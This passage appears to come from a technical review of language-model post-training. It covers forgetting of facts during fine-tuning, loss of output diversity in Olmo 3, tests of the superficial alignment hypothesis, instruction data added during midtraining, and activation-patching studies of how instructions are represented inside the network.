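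To find the cause of the damage, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries some invented places are in. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After training on a million facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. In a smaller test with 10,000 facts, the drop was 10.3 points for realistic names, 2.1 for codes, and in between for mixtures. The model couldn't have known any of these facts, so if the damage came from learning to answer without knowledge, both kinds of name should have been equally harmful. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that learning about Bergadena interferes with what the model knows about cities it represents similarly, such as Milan.

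This is good evidence about why a model forgets, but it leaves much of Schulman's argument untested. Kaplan and colleagues counted a wrong answer only if the model had previously answered the question correctly. Schulman was also concerned with whether a model would guess or say it didn't know when asked a question it could never answer.

### Forgetting and the model's own answers

Kaplan and colleagues also reduced the forgetting from about 15 points to 2 without reinforcement learning. After one pass through the familiar facts, they froze a copy of the model, then trained on all the facts while penalizing predictions that differed from the copy's. This is a KL penalty like InstructGPT's, but applied to the training examples instead of answers the model writes. The model still learned nearly all the new facts. Penalizing changes to the parameters worked much less well. When they fine-tuned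 on 15,000 Alpaca examples, factual accuracy fell 1.7 points with the KL penalty and 7.4 without it, and the AlpacaEval score was slightly higher with the penalty.

Mixing in familiar facts is a simpler remedy, but its results are less consistent. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a small number of familiar facts late in training reduced hallucination. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), replaying old facts alongside new ones only partly prevented the damage.

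On-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it has just written, may limit forgetting for a related reason. The model already considers those answers fairly likely, so reinforcing some of them should change its predictions less than copying someone else's text. Wang and colleagues' scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, fit this idea:

| Base model | Untuned | SFT | RLSR | SFT, then RLSR |
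|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.0 | 23.1 | 32.7 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0 | 41.6 | 44.3 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 58.1 | 55.4 | 58.1 | 55.8 |

RLSR preserved the base models' scores but could not restore what supervised fine-tuning had already removed. The comparison is not entirely fair, because supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate 10 to 30 times higher, which alone could have caused more forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues' experiment also shows that a model can retain old knowledge while learning from text it didn't write, as long as its predictions stay close to the old ones.

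### Correcting the model's own text

A model trained only on demonstrations learns by continuing text that someone else wrote well. In use, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers often give this as a reason for on-policy training, which would let the model learn to recover from its mistakes. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this argument applies to language models in the usual way, since a model can't take back a token it has written. The argument seems more plausible for reasoning models, which can notice an error and correct it later.

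On-policy distillation trains a model on its own text without a reward for the finished answer. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model scores each token based on the probability it assigns to that token. Supervised fine-tuning also gives feedback on every token, but it uses fixed text. RLVR uses the model's own text but gives only one score per answer.

Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, combined these methods in different orders, mainly with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and a 14-billion-parameter teacher. They measured accuracy on six mathematics tests and one science test. In one comparison, they trained students to about the same accuracy with either on-policy distillation or supervised fine-tuning, then applied RLVR. The distilled students ended up more accurate, and the difference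 grew with more reinforcement learning. This suggests that training on its own text had taught the student something useful that its accuracy before RLVR didn't reflect.

The order of the stages strongly affected the student's score. A student that had already been through RLVR started distillation at 38.5% and fell to 28.4%, even as its predictions became more like the teacher's. Brief supervised fine-tuning before distillation raised the student's best score from 33.6% to 35.4% and prevented a later decline. The best recipe applied RLVR to the teacher, then brief supervised fine-tuning to the student, and then on-policy distillation. It reached 43.8%, compared with 29.2% for distillation alone, but required more training in total. None of these tests measured instruction following.

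### Unfamiliar requests and repetitive answers

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested whether RLHF helps a model handle prompts unlike its training data. They compared LLaMA 7B models after supervised fine-tuning, after PPO, and with best-of-16 sampling from the supervised model. They trained the summarization models on Reddit posts and also tested them on news articles. For instruction following, they used AlpacaFarm's models and tested them on AlpacaEval and on new requests with several steps.

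GPT-4 rated the PPO models above the supervised models on every test. But the PPO models were already better on familiar prompts, so the researchers also measured how much each model's win rate fell on unfamiliar ones. The decline was similar for all three methods on news articles and on AlpacaEval. The PPO model's win rate fell much less than the others' only on the requests with several steps. The paper's claim that RLHF generalizes better therefore rests mainly on one test. The PPO models were also trained using human comparisons that were not used to train the supervised models. For summaries, best-of-16 sampling with the same kind of reward model did better than PPO.

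PPO clearly reduced variety in the summaries. Kirk and colleagues had each model summarize each of 500 posts 16 times. The PPO model's summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the supervised model's. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, which supports the suspicion that RLHF can push a model toward one style whatever the prompt. Strengthening the KL penalty made the summaries worse and even less varied. The researchers found no meaningful differences in variety between the instruction-following models, perhaps because their measures were designed for short texts.

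### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Kirk and colleagues started their comparison from a supervised model, so they couldn't measure how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss from the base model onward. They used 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, the Think and Instruct models after each of their three stages, and six RL-Zero models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values.

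The researchers measured variety in meaning as the average distance between the embeddings of answers to the same prompt, ignoring any written-out reasoning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
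| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The same training stages affected Think and Instruct differently, so the training method alone doesn't explain the loss of variety. Think lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, where its 2.3 million examples came from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's examples came from more sources, and it kept more variety until DPO. By the end, the two had lost about the same amount.

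Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its variety, and Instruct's broader data restored some of it. Supervised fine-tuning reduced variety with one dataset and increased it with another, which is good evidence that the data matters. This doesn't show that the number of teachers was the cause, because the datasets also differed in tasks and format.

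When the researchers made the Think models answer directly, without writing out their reasoning, the variety of answers hardly changed, so the written reasoning was not what made the answers so similar. Accuracy fell by 8 to 32 points on the tasks with checkable answers.

The RL-Zero result shows that reinforcement learning need not remove much variety, at least with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. But the RL-Zero models had also improved less than Think and Instruct. They solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct, and their stories were no better than the base model's. Reinforcement learning can still sharply narrow answers on a particular task. On GSM8K, it removed variety from Instruct equal to 37% of the base model's. It may also have contributed indirectly to Think's loss of variety, because Think imitated DeepSeek-R1,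 which had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

The answers became more alike in meaning but not in wording. Think's stories varied much more in their word sequences than the base model's, but their variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* likewise found that supervised and reward-based training affect the variety of token predictions and of whole answers differently.

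Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers, which were not worth keeping, so Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers only. On IFEval, 83% of the loss remained, so the model had mostly narrowed its range of acceptable answers. On the mathematics tasks, 57% to 64% remained. On the programming tests, 38% remained on one and less than 10% on HumanEval, where nearly all the loss came from removing wrong programs. However, text embeddings may miss differences between programs, and Think's correct solutions were fairly similar to one another on a measure based on program structure.

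Variety among correct answers is useful when software samples many answers and takes the most common one. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning both got about 49% right on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

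Stories and questions about values have no answer key that could separate good variety from bad. Think and Instruct both lost about 63% of the base model's variety in stories, yet a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. On questions about contested values, Think lost 78% of the variety. The researchers could tell that its answers had become more alike, but not which points of view had disappeared.

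## How much of instruction following comes from pretraining, 2024 to 2026

Imitation and reinforcement learning both start from a base model, and comparing them doesn't show how much either adds to what that model could already do. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues proposed that post-training adds very little. From 2024, researchers tested this claim with larger amounts of post-training, and in 2026 one group defined it precisely. Meanwhile, developers had begun to include instructions in pretraining data, which makes it harder to tell from recent base models how much post-training adds.

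### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for post-training, then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They add that, if this is right, "a rather small set of examples" is enough to tune a base model.

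None of these terms is defined. A base model may get an arithmetic problem wrong when it answers at once and right when it writes out the steps. Training it to write out the steps changes the format of its answers, but also raises its score on a mathematics test. Whether it has gained a capability depends on how "capability" is defined. "Almost entirely" and "rather small" are not quantified, and the corollary includes no standard for how good the tuned model has to be.

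### Scores that keep rising with more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested a stricter version. In their reading, pretraining supplies all of a model's knowledge, post-training teaches mainly style, and a small number of examples brings a model to its best performance on a task. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data for one task at a time. The score $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

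$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model and dataset. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the fitted curves imply that ten times as much data multiplies the score by 1.35 on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. On IFEval the factor is 1.21 with Conifer, a dataset of requests with many constraints, and 1.12 with Dolly, whose requests don't contain such constraints. The IFEval results also followed the curve less closely. No score can follow this formula forever, since it has no upper limit, but within the range tested a few hundred examples were clearly not enough to get the best out of a model.

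Their most telling experiment trained Llama 3 on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems, and the mathematics-trained model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged their answers to the same problems, it chose the LIMA-trained model's 84.4% of the time and the other model's 0.24% of the time. LIMA's original results also came from comparisons of whole answers, so they are poor evidence about abilities such as arithmetic.

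Raghavendra and colleagues then sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis would suggest, but reasoning and calculation errors kept falling with more data. Scores rose similarly on a newly written set of problems, so the models had not simply memorized test questions.

The evidence about knowledge is weaker. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on 100 news events from after its pretraining data ended, and it then correctly answered 65 of 100 direct questions about them. A copy first trained on multi-step reasoning answered 81. Post-training can therefore add facts, and training on reasoning first can help a model learn them. But a hundred facts are very few compared with what a model learns from trillions of tokens, so the result contradicts the claim that all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, but not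 the claim that almost all of it does.

### Reasoning and the output layer

The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of numbers representing the text so far by a large matrix to produce a score for every possible next token. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) used this layer to separate superficial changes from deeper ones. They froze the other layers of the base Llama 2 model and trained only the last one to match the token probabilities of Llama 2-Chat. They called whatever the base model gained this way superficial knowledge, because the earlier layers still processed the text as before.

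| Model | GSM8K: base | New output layer | Chat version | TruthfulQA: base | New output layer | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 23% | 55% | 71% |

The new output layer was enough to eliminate toxic and harmful answers on the safety tests, and it accounted for 58% of the improvement in mathematics and 78% of the improvement in truthfulness. In one problem about the total cost of some pastries, the model with the new layer laid out the steps much as the chat version did, but added 204, 160 and 330 and got 894 instead of 694. Chen and colleagues concluded that post-training also improves reasoning in ways that restyling can't. Their experiment shows that changing the last layer is not enough, but the base model may still have been able to add, since a prompt or a small change elsewhere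 in the network might have brought out the right answer.

Lin and colleagues had found that a tuned model and its base model disagree mostly near the start of an answer, but the disagreement seems to last longer with reasoning models. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and a 1.5-billion-parameter base model from the same family. After the opening, the two disagreed on about 20% of tokens, and this later rose to about 30% and stayed there. The difference in size doesn't explain the rise, because a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model agreed closely with the large one throughout. However, most of the disputed tokens were words like "wait" and "perhaps" at the start of sentences, so the comparison shows that the difference persists through a long answer but gives little evidence of how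 deep it is.

In his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert accepts that base models contain a lot of unused potential but objects to calling post-training superficial. He compares it to a Formula 1 team's work on a car during the season, when the chassis stays the same but the car gets much faster. When the Allen Institute for AI released a second version of its small model OLMoE Instruct, new post-training raised the average benchmark score from 35 to 48, with most of the pretraining unchanged. Base models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems also learn to write long chains of reasoning, and then do better on a range of other reasoning tests.

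Lambert expects the hypothesis to fit even less well as developers do more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used about 147,000 processor-hours for R1's reinforcement learning, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million it had used to pretrain the base model, and the scale has grown since. These examples show that post-training strongly affects a model's final performance, but not whether it teaches new abilities or brings out existing ones. The answer also depends on where pretraining ends, since Lambert counts midtraining, the late phase of pretraining on selected data, as part of post-training.

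### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the undefined terms with a measure of information. They define a task $T$ by a distribution $p$ of inputs and a function $S$ that scores outputs. For IFEval, the inputs are prompts and the score is the average success in meeting their constraints. The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches that score:

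$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \left\{ \text{len}(P) : \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[S(x, P(x))\big] \ge \delta \right\}$$

They then define $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ the same way, except that the program can also use a model's parameters $\theta$, which don't count toward the program's length.

A program that scored 70% on IFEval without using a model would have to contain everything needed to understand English requests and write about their subjects, so it would presumably be enormous. A program that can use a model only has to contain what the model lacks. The difference in length between the two programs is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

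In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many complex tasks of practical interest need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can reach at each program length. They don't set a threshold for either length or score, and leave the reader to decide what counts as superficial.

The definition extends Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. No general procedure can compute either quantity, so researchers can only build programs that reach the target score and measure their length. If a million-bit program reaches it, the complexity is at most a million bits, but a shorter program may exist.

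### Turning data, adapters and prompts into programs

Supporters of the hypothesis had pointed to small datasets, small changes to a model's parameters, and prompts that need no training. The new definition puts these on one scale, because a researcher can write each as a Python program and count its bits, excluding standard software libraries.

**Training data.** The program contains training examples, fine-tunes the model on them when it runs, and then answers the test questions. It stores the examples in compressed form and uses the model to decompress them. A token that the model assigns probability $q$ takes about $-\log_2 q$ bits, so a token at 50% takes one bit and one at 8% takes 3.6. Examples that the model predicts well therefore add little to the program's length.

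An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that modifies a frozen model. The usual method, LoRA, represents the change to a matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs using $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ numbers, where $r$ is a small whole number chosen by the researcher. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 1$, LoRA uses 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. At 16 bits each, those 8,192 numbers take up about 131,000 bits. The program contains the finished adapter, so the data that trained it adds nothing to the program's length.

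The program contains a compressed prompt with worked examples and sometimes, as in URIAL, an explanation of the task. It decompresses the prompt and adds it before every test question.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs of each kind and kept the best score at each length. Prompts did best among the shortest programs, training data in the middle, and adapters among the longest. One short program, of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score on GSM8K to 72.2%, while none of the three pretrained models in the study scored above 29.6% unaided. The Python script took up more than half of those bits.

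### Olmo 3 before and after pretraining

The researchers repeated the search with random parameters, with a pretrained model and with a post-trained one to see what each phase of training contributes. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with random parameters, the best program of any length scored 26.6% on IFEval. This is well above zero, probably because even nonsense can meet some constraints. The best score on GSM8K, where luck helps less, was 1.1%.

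With the pretrained Olmo 3, the best IFEval score rose to 68.5%, using a program of about 25 million bits (3 megabytes, or roughly 1,500 pages of uncompressed text). That is tiny compared with the 23.7 terabytes of pretraining data but large for a change of format, and programs of 100,000 bits still scored far below the maximum. With the post-trained model, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits improved the score little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues concluded that pretraining makes strong performance possible, while post-training greatly reduces the information needed to reach it.

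The 42-point difference between random and pretrained parameters is good evidence that meeting constraints depends heavily on pretraining. However, the programs were trained on answers from the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, which had already been through reinforcement learning on the same kind of prompt. IFEval has no training set, so the researchers took 15,000 prompts with constraints from Tülu 3's data, had Olmo 3 Think answer each one ten times, and kept 37,000 correct answers. The programs therefore draw on earlier post-training that their length doesn't account for.

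### How far this answers the critics

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Raghavendra and Lambert that complexity depends on the target score. A short program may reach a good score even if the last few points need far more information, so a score that keeps rising with more data doesn't contradict their version of the hypothesis. For example, a 151-kilobyte program brought the larger Olmo 3 to 78.4% on GSM8K, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. The reply is fair, but it defends a weaker claim than the original. Even if many tasks have short programs, post-training could still add a great deal on other tasks, or at higher scores.

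Their reply to Chen and colleagues is more convincing. When they trained only the output layer of Olmo 3, the program was longer and the score lower than with other methods. The output layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 131 million parameters, which take about 2 billion bits at full precision. A change elsewhere in the network can be much smaller and work better, so it is hard to see why only changes to the last layer should count as superficial.

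Lambert's point about computing power is harder to answer in these terms, because the length of a program doesn't depend on how long it takes to run. The rules of chess and a script for learning by self-play make a short program, but with enormous computation it can produce a very strong player without any pretrained model. In the same way, months of reinforcement learning could count as a short program. Post-training may therefore add little information and still improve the model a great deal. The measure also leaves out the effort of finding the program, which can be large even when the program is short, as with guessing the combination of a safe.

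All the reported lengths are upper bounds, and some are probably very loose. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the reported program for reaching its best score on GSM8K is about 50 billion bits long, roughly the size of the entire model. But the compressed training set takes up only about 30 million bits. In principle, a program that stored this data and repeated the training should reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length. The researchers could not estimate how long a program would have to be without any model, so they could not calculate how much information pretraining supplies.

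Another problem with the comparison before and after post-training is that both Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 were post-trained on data like IFEval's and GSM8K's. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain why such short programs were enough afterward. They added tests on translation and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but neither measures how well a model meets constraints. Their "pretrained" model also appears to be Olmo 3 at the end of its first training stage. If so, some of what they credit to post-training may have come from the midtraining in between.

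### Instructions inside the base model

Olmo 3's midtraining data differs greatly from ordinary web text. Ettinger and colleagues used 100 billion tokens, of which 1.1 billion came from Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning data and 5 billion from FLAN. Another 8.3 billion were written-out reasoning from nine sources, and about 14 billion were other questions and answers written by models. The Tülu 3 data was nearly 1,500 times as large as LIMA's training set. A later stage, which taught the model to handle long texts, drew two thirds of its data from the midtraining mixture.

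Instruction data also influenced the first stage, though less directly. To choose good web pages, the researchers trained a classifier to recognize text similar to a set of examples, which included people's conversations with ChatGPT and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They repeated the highest-scoring pages several times in the training data and dropped many of the lowest-scoring ones. This favored pages that read like an assistant's explanations, even if they weren't instructions with answers.

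Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining on 100 billion tokens with and without instructions and reasoning traces. Including them raised the average score on tests for base models from 48.8 to 50.7, and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. The tests covered knowledge, mathematics and code, so they don't measure how much better the model became at following instructions. The experiment also didn't separate the effect of instructions from that of reasoning traces. Some of the gain may have come from test questions in the training data, because the researchers hadn't yet removed them and FLAN turned out to contain many.

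The team also tested whether the instruction data should keep the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. With these tokens, the model's GSM8K score fell from 49.4% to 0. The model could still do the arithmetic, but it had started printing the special tokens in its answers, which mostly prevented the scoring program from finding the result. A chat layout in ordinary text caused only a small drop, to 46.0%. The team eventually removed the layout as well and separated instructions from answers with blank lines. Someone who tested the base model only with a chat template could therefore easily mistake its unfamiliarity with the template for a lack of experience with instructions.

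The added instruction data weakens any argument that a recent base model learned to follow instructions from ordinary text. If such a model behaves like an assistant after a short prompt or training on a thousand answers, it may only be using what it learned from instruction data late in pretraining. The same applies to reinforcement learning that starts from Olmo 3's final base model. Outsiders can't check this for models such as Llama 3.1, whose developers don't publish their pretraining data.

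Hewitt and colleagues noted in 2024 that instruction tuning during pretraining was becoming common and would make their results less surprising. They therefore also tested OLMo-7B from February 2024, an older and weaker model whose developers had not intentionally included instruction data. Response tuning, which trains on answers alone, worked about as well for it as for Llama-2-7B, so the method does not require deliberately added instruction data. They reported results for the hand-written rules only with Llama-2-7B, which leaves the rules without this check.

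The word "intentionally" matters because the web is full of forums and help pages where an answer follows a question, and OLMo had surely seen many of them. GPT-3 had too, but its pretraining ended before FLAN or ChatGPT existed, and Self-Instruct could still teach it to follow instructions using answers it had written itself. These older models show that a base model can learn to connect requests with answers from ordinary text, but not how much the added instruction data contributes to a recent model's ability to meet constraints. Outsiders could estimate that by giving the same small amount of tuning to Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after midtraining, both of which the Allen Institute has published, and comparing their IFEval scores.

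## What changes inside the network, 2023 to 2026

Test scores show how post-training changes a model's behavior, but not how the network produces that behavior. With open models, researchers can compare the internal states of a base model and its tuned versions, and alter those states to see how they affect the model's behavior. Base models turn out to represent instructions internally before any tuning, but it is less clear what tuning adds.

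### Layers, attention and activations

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token in a text. The list at first represents only the token itself, and a stack of layers then updates it. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 has 16 layers and the 7-billion-parameter version has 32. In each layer, several attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and weights determine how much each head takes from each token. A feed-forward network then processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

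Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Unlike parameters, they differ for every input. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations at the end of an instruction can't contain anything about the text that follows.

### How much the answer depends on the instruction

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, measured how much each word in a prompt influences each word in the answer. They defined the importance of prompt token $x_n$ for answer token $y_m$ as

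$$I_{n,m} = p(y_m \mid Z_m) - p(y_m \mid Z_{m,/n})$$

where $Z_m$ is the prompt plus the answer so far, and $Z_{m,/n}$ is the same text without $x_n$. If a model gives "formal" a probability of 40% when the prompt includes the word "tone" and 10% when it doesn't, the importance is 0.3. Wu and colleagues approximated these values with gradients, because recomputing the answer without each word would take too long. They then combined them into a score that is high for words that influence many parts of an answer.

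They compared LLaMA with its fine-tuned version Vicuna. One prompt asked the models to analyze the tone of an email. Both models began by repeating the email, but only Vicuna went on to describe its tone. The table gives the average score of the instruction words on three sets of prompts.

| Prompts | Vicuna, instruction followed | Vicuna, not followed | Vicuna, all answers | LLaMA, all answers |
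|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 1.23 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| LIMA | 1.62 | 1.28 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| MT-Bench | 1.46 | 0.93 | 1.34 | 1.18 |

Instruction words influenced Vicuna's answers more than LLaMA's, but their influence differed more between Vicuna's successes and failures than between the two models. Each influence score also depends on what the model wrote. If a model copies an email, its output will depend on the email's words, so a low score for the instruction words could be a result of ignoring the instruction rather than the cause.

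*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) compared models' attention to the same sentences with and without an instruction in front. Even without instruction tuning, LLaMA's attention changed when the instruction was added, especially in the early layers. In the deeper layers, the effect faded for LLaMA but grew for its tuned versions, Alpaca and Vicuna.

### Which layers change most

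Later comparisons also found the largest differences near the output. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) reported that the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B had similar activations on ordinary web text but differed in the later layers when given instructions.

Zhao, Gong and colleagues studied this in more detail with Mistral 7B and four sizes of OLMo 2 in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, a standard measure of similarity between the base and fine-tuned models' activations stayed above 0.98 for about the first 56 layers, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. When the researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model themselves, the last layer's parameters changed about twice as much as those of the early layers.

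Larger changes in the last layers, which are closest to the choice of words, do not necessarily support the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the layers that change most may not be the ones where training helps most. To test this, the researchers divided each model into five blocks of layers and trained small adapters in only some of them. On the mathematics problems in GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% with adapters in only the second block and 28% with adapters in every layer. Training only the last block worked poorly, with the 1-billion-parameter model scoring 13.5%, compared with 19% when adapters were in every layer.

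The best choice of blocks varied with model size, and the advantage was only 3 points for the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models. Trying several combinations and reporting the best could produce a difference that small by chance. These tests also measured mathematics, knowledge and the handling of toxic language, so they don't show which layers a model needs to follow instructions.

Swapping layers between the base and tuned models should have been a more direct test, but the effects were tiny. Replacing a fifth of the 13-billion-parameter base model's layers with tuned ones changed its MMLU accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

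### Copying an instruction between runs

Researchers use activation patching to find out what an internal state causes. They run a model on one input, save some of its activations, and copy them into a run on another input. If the answer to the second input changes, the copied activations must contain information that can affect the answer.

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, used this method to look for representations of instructions. They studied OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters at three points in training: the base model, the model after SFT, and the model after both SFT and DPO. They wrote pairs of tasks that apply different instructions to the same query, so only the instruction determines which kind of answer is correct. Given an adjective such as "hot", the model had to state either its antonym or its comparative form. Given an animal,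 it had to state either its typical color or whether it can fly.

The model first processed the full prompt, with the instruction before the query. In a second run, the researchers replaced the instruction with a single filler token. They then copied the activations of the instruction's last token, a period or colon, into the filler token's position at one or more layers. The model had computed those activations before it reached the query, so if they make the right answer more likely, it must have already formed a usable representation of the instruction. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call these representations instruction vectors.

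The main measure of the effect was reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer is the model's most probable next token, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. The table shows the largest average gain from copying one or two layers.

| Task | 1B: base | SFT | DPO | 7B: base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Comparative | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
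| Color | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Can it fly? | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The effects are modest. A gain of 0.17 is about equal to moving the right answer from far down the list to sixth place. Copying hardly improved the rank on two harder tasks, counting objects and judging whether an indirect reply means yes or no. But the base models benefited about as much as the tuned ones, which is good evidence that pretraining is enough to create such representations.

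Bigoulaeva and colleagues also wrote 200 rephrasings of each instruction and trained a simple classifier to identify the task from the activations. The classifier was right more than 98% of the time for both base and tuned models. This is weaker evidence, because rephrasings of one instruction probably share words like "antonym" or "color", so a classifier could succeed by detecting the topic.

### Layers that work together

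Copying two layers at once often helped more than the separate effects of the two layers would suggest. With $f$ as the gain from copying, Bigoulaeva and colleagues express this as

$$f(x_i \cup x_j) \ge f(x_i) + f(x_j)$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the instruction's activations at layers $i$ and $j$. They call this property superadditivity. In the 1-billion-parameter base model, copying layers 4 and 8 together gave the 0.17 gain on the flying task, while neither layer gave more than 0.05 alone. A researcher who tested one layer at a time would have underestimated both.

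The pattern is less general than the paper suggests. For antonyms in the SFT version of that model, layer 3 alone gave a gain of 0.14, and adding layer 14 or 15 made no difference. The paper's statistical test doesn't settle the matter either. For each of 100 samples, the researchers recorded a 1 if the inequality held and a 0 if it didn't. They report t-statistics of −985 and below, which are far too extreme for a comparison between the average of those scores and 0.5. Comparing the average with 50 would produce t-statistics of this size, so the researchers appear to have entered 50% as 50 instead of 0.5. If so, any data would have looked significant.

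### Does tuning teach the model to use the representation?

If base models already represent instructions, tuning might teach the later layers to act on them, as Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue. They describe an instruction vector as a "circuit selector" that determines which of the later attention heads process the query. They conclude that a base model can build the vector but needs instruction tuning before the vector can select those heads.

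Their evidence comes from a second method, which traces how information flows through the 1-billion-parameter models. They replaced each nonlinear step in the network with a linear one that gives the same result for the prompt being studied. The output is then a sum of contributions, each following one path from an input token through a series of attention heads. There are far too many paths to examine them all, so the researchers followed only the tokens to which each head attended most. They kept a path if its contribution alone ranked the right answer among the top 100 tokens.

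Many of these paths started at the end of the instruction. In the flying task, however, the instruction has two sentences, the second of which is only a request to print "yes" or "no", and most paths started at the end of the first. The representation therefore seems to form as soon as the model has read a complete task description. For the two adjective tasks, the paths from the end of the instruction used nearly the same heads in the early layers but different ones later, which is consistent with the instruction selecting the later computation.

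But the paper describes this pattern across its models, not only in the tuned ones. To distinguish the models, it compares the layers that mattered most in patching with those whose heads were most active on the traced paths. For antonyms, it links the tuned models to layers 14 and 15 and the base model to layers 0 and 1. Yet layer 14 or 15 also appears in seven of the base model's ten best three-layer combinations, compared with eight for the SFT model and nine for the DPO model.

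For comparatives, the paper points to layer 11, which appears in eight of the ten best combinations for each tuned model and three for the base model. Those counts use the change in the answer's raw score. By the answer's rank, which the researchers consider more reliable, layer 11 appears in none of the tuned models' ten best combinations. The claim that tuning is necessary for selecting the later computation is therefore plausible but poorly supported. Tracing paths also leaves the network unchanged, so it can't show that the later heads cause the answer.

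### Giving a base model the tuned model's activations

Transferring activations from a tuned model to its base model is a more direct test. If the base model then responds correctly, its later layers must already be able to use the transferred activations.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, studied instruction following with function vectors. To find the attention heads that contribute most, they averaged each head's output over prompts that the model answered correctly, then inserted the average into prompts with irrelevant text in place of the instruction. They summed the average outputs of the 20 most helpful heads into a function vector and inserted it about a third of the way through the network. With no instruction in the prompt, this raised accuracy on short tasks from below 20% to above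 50% in the best models.

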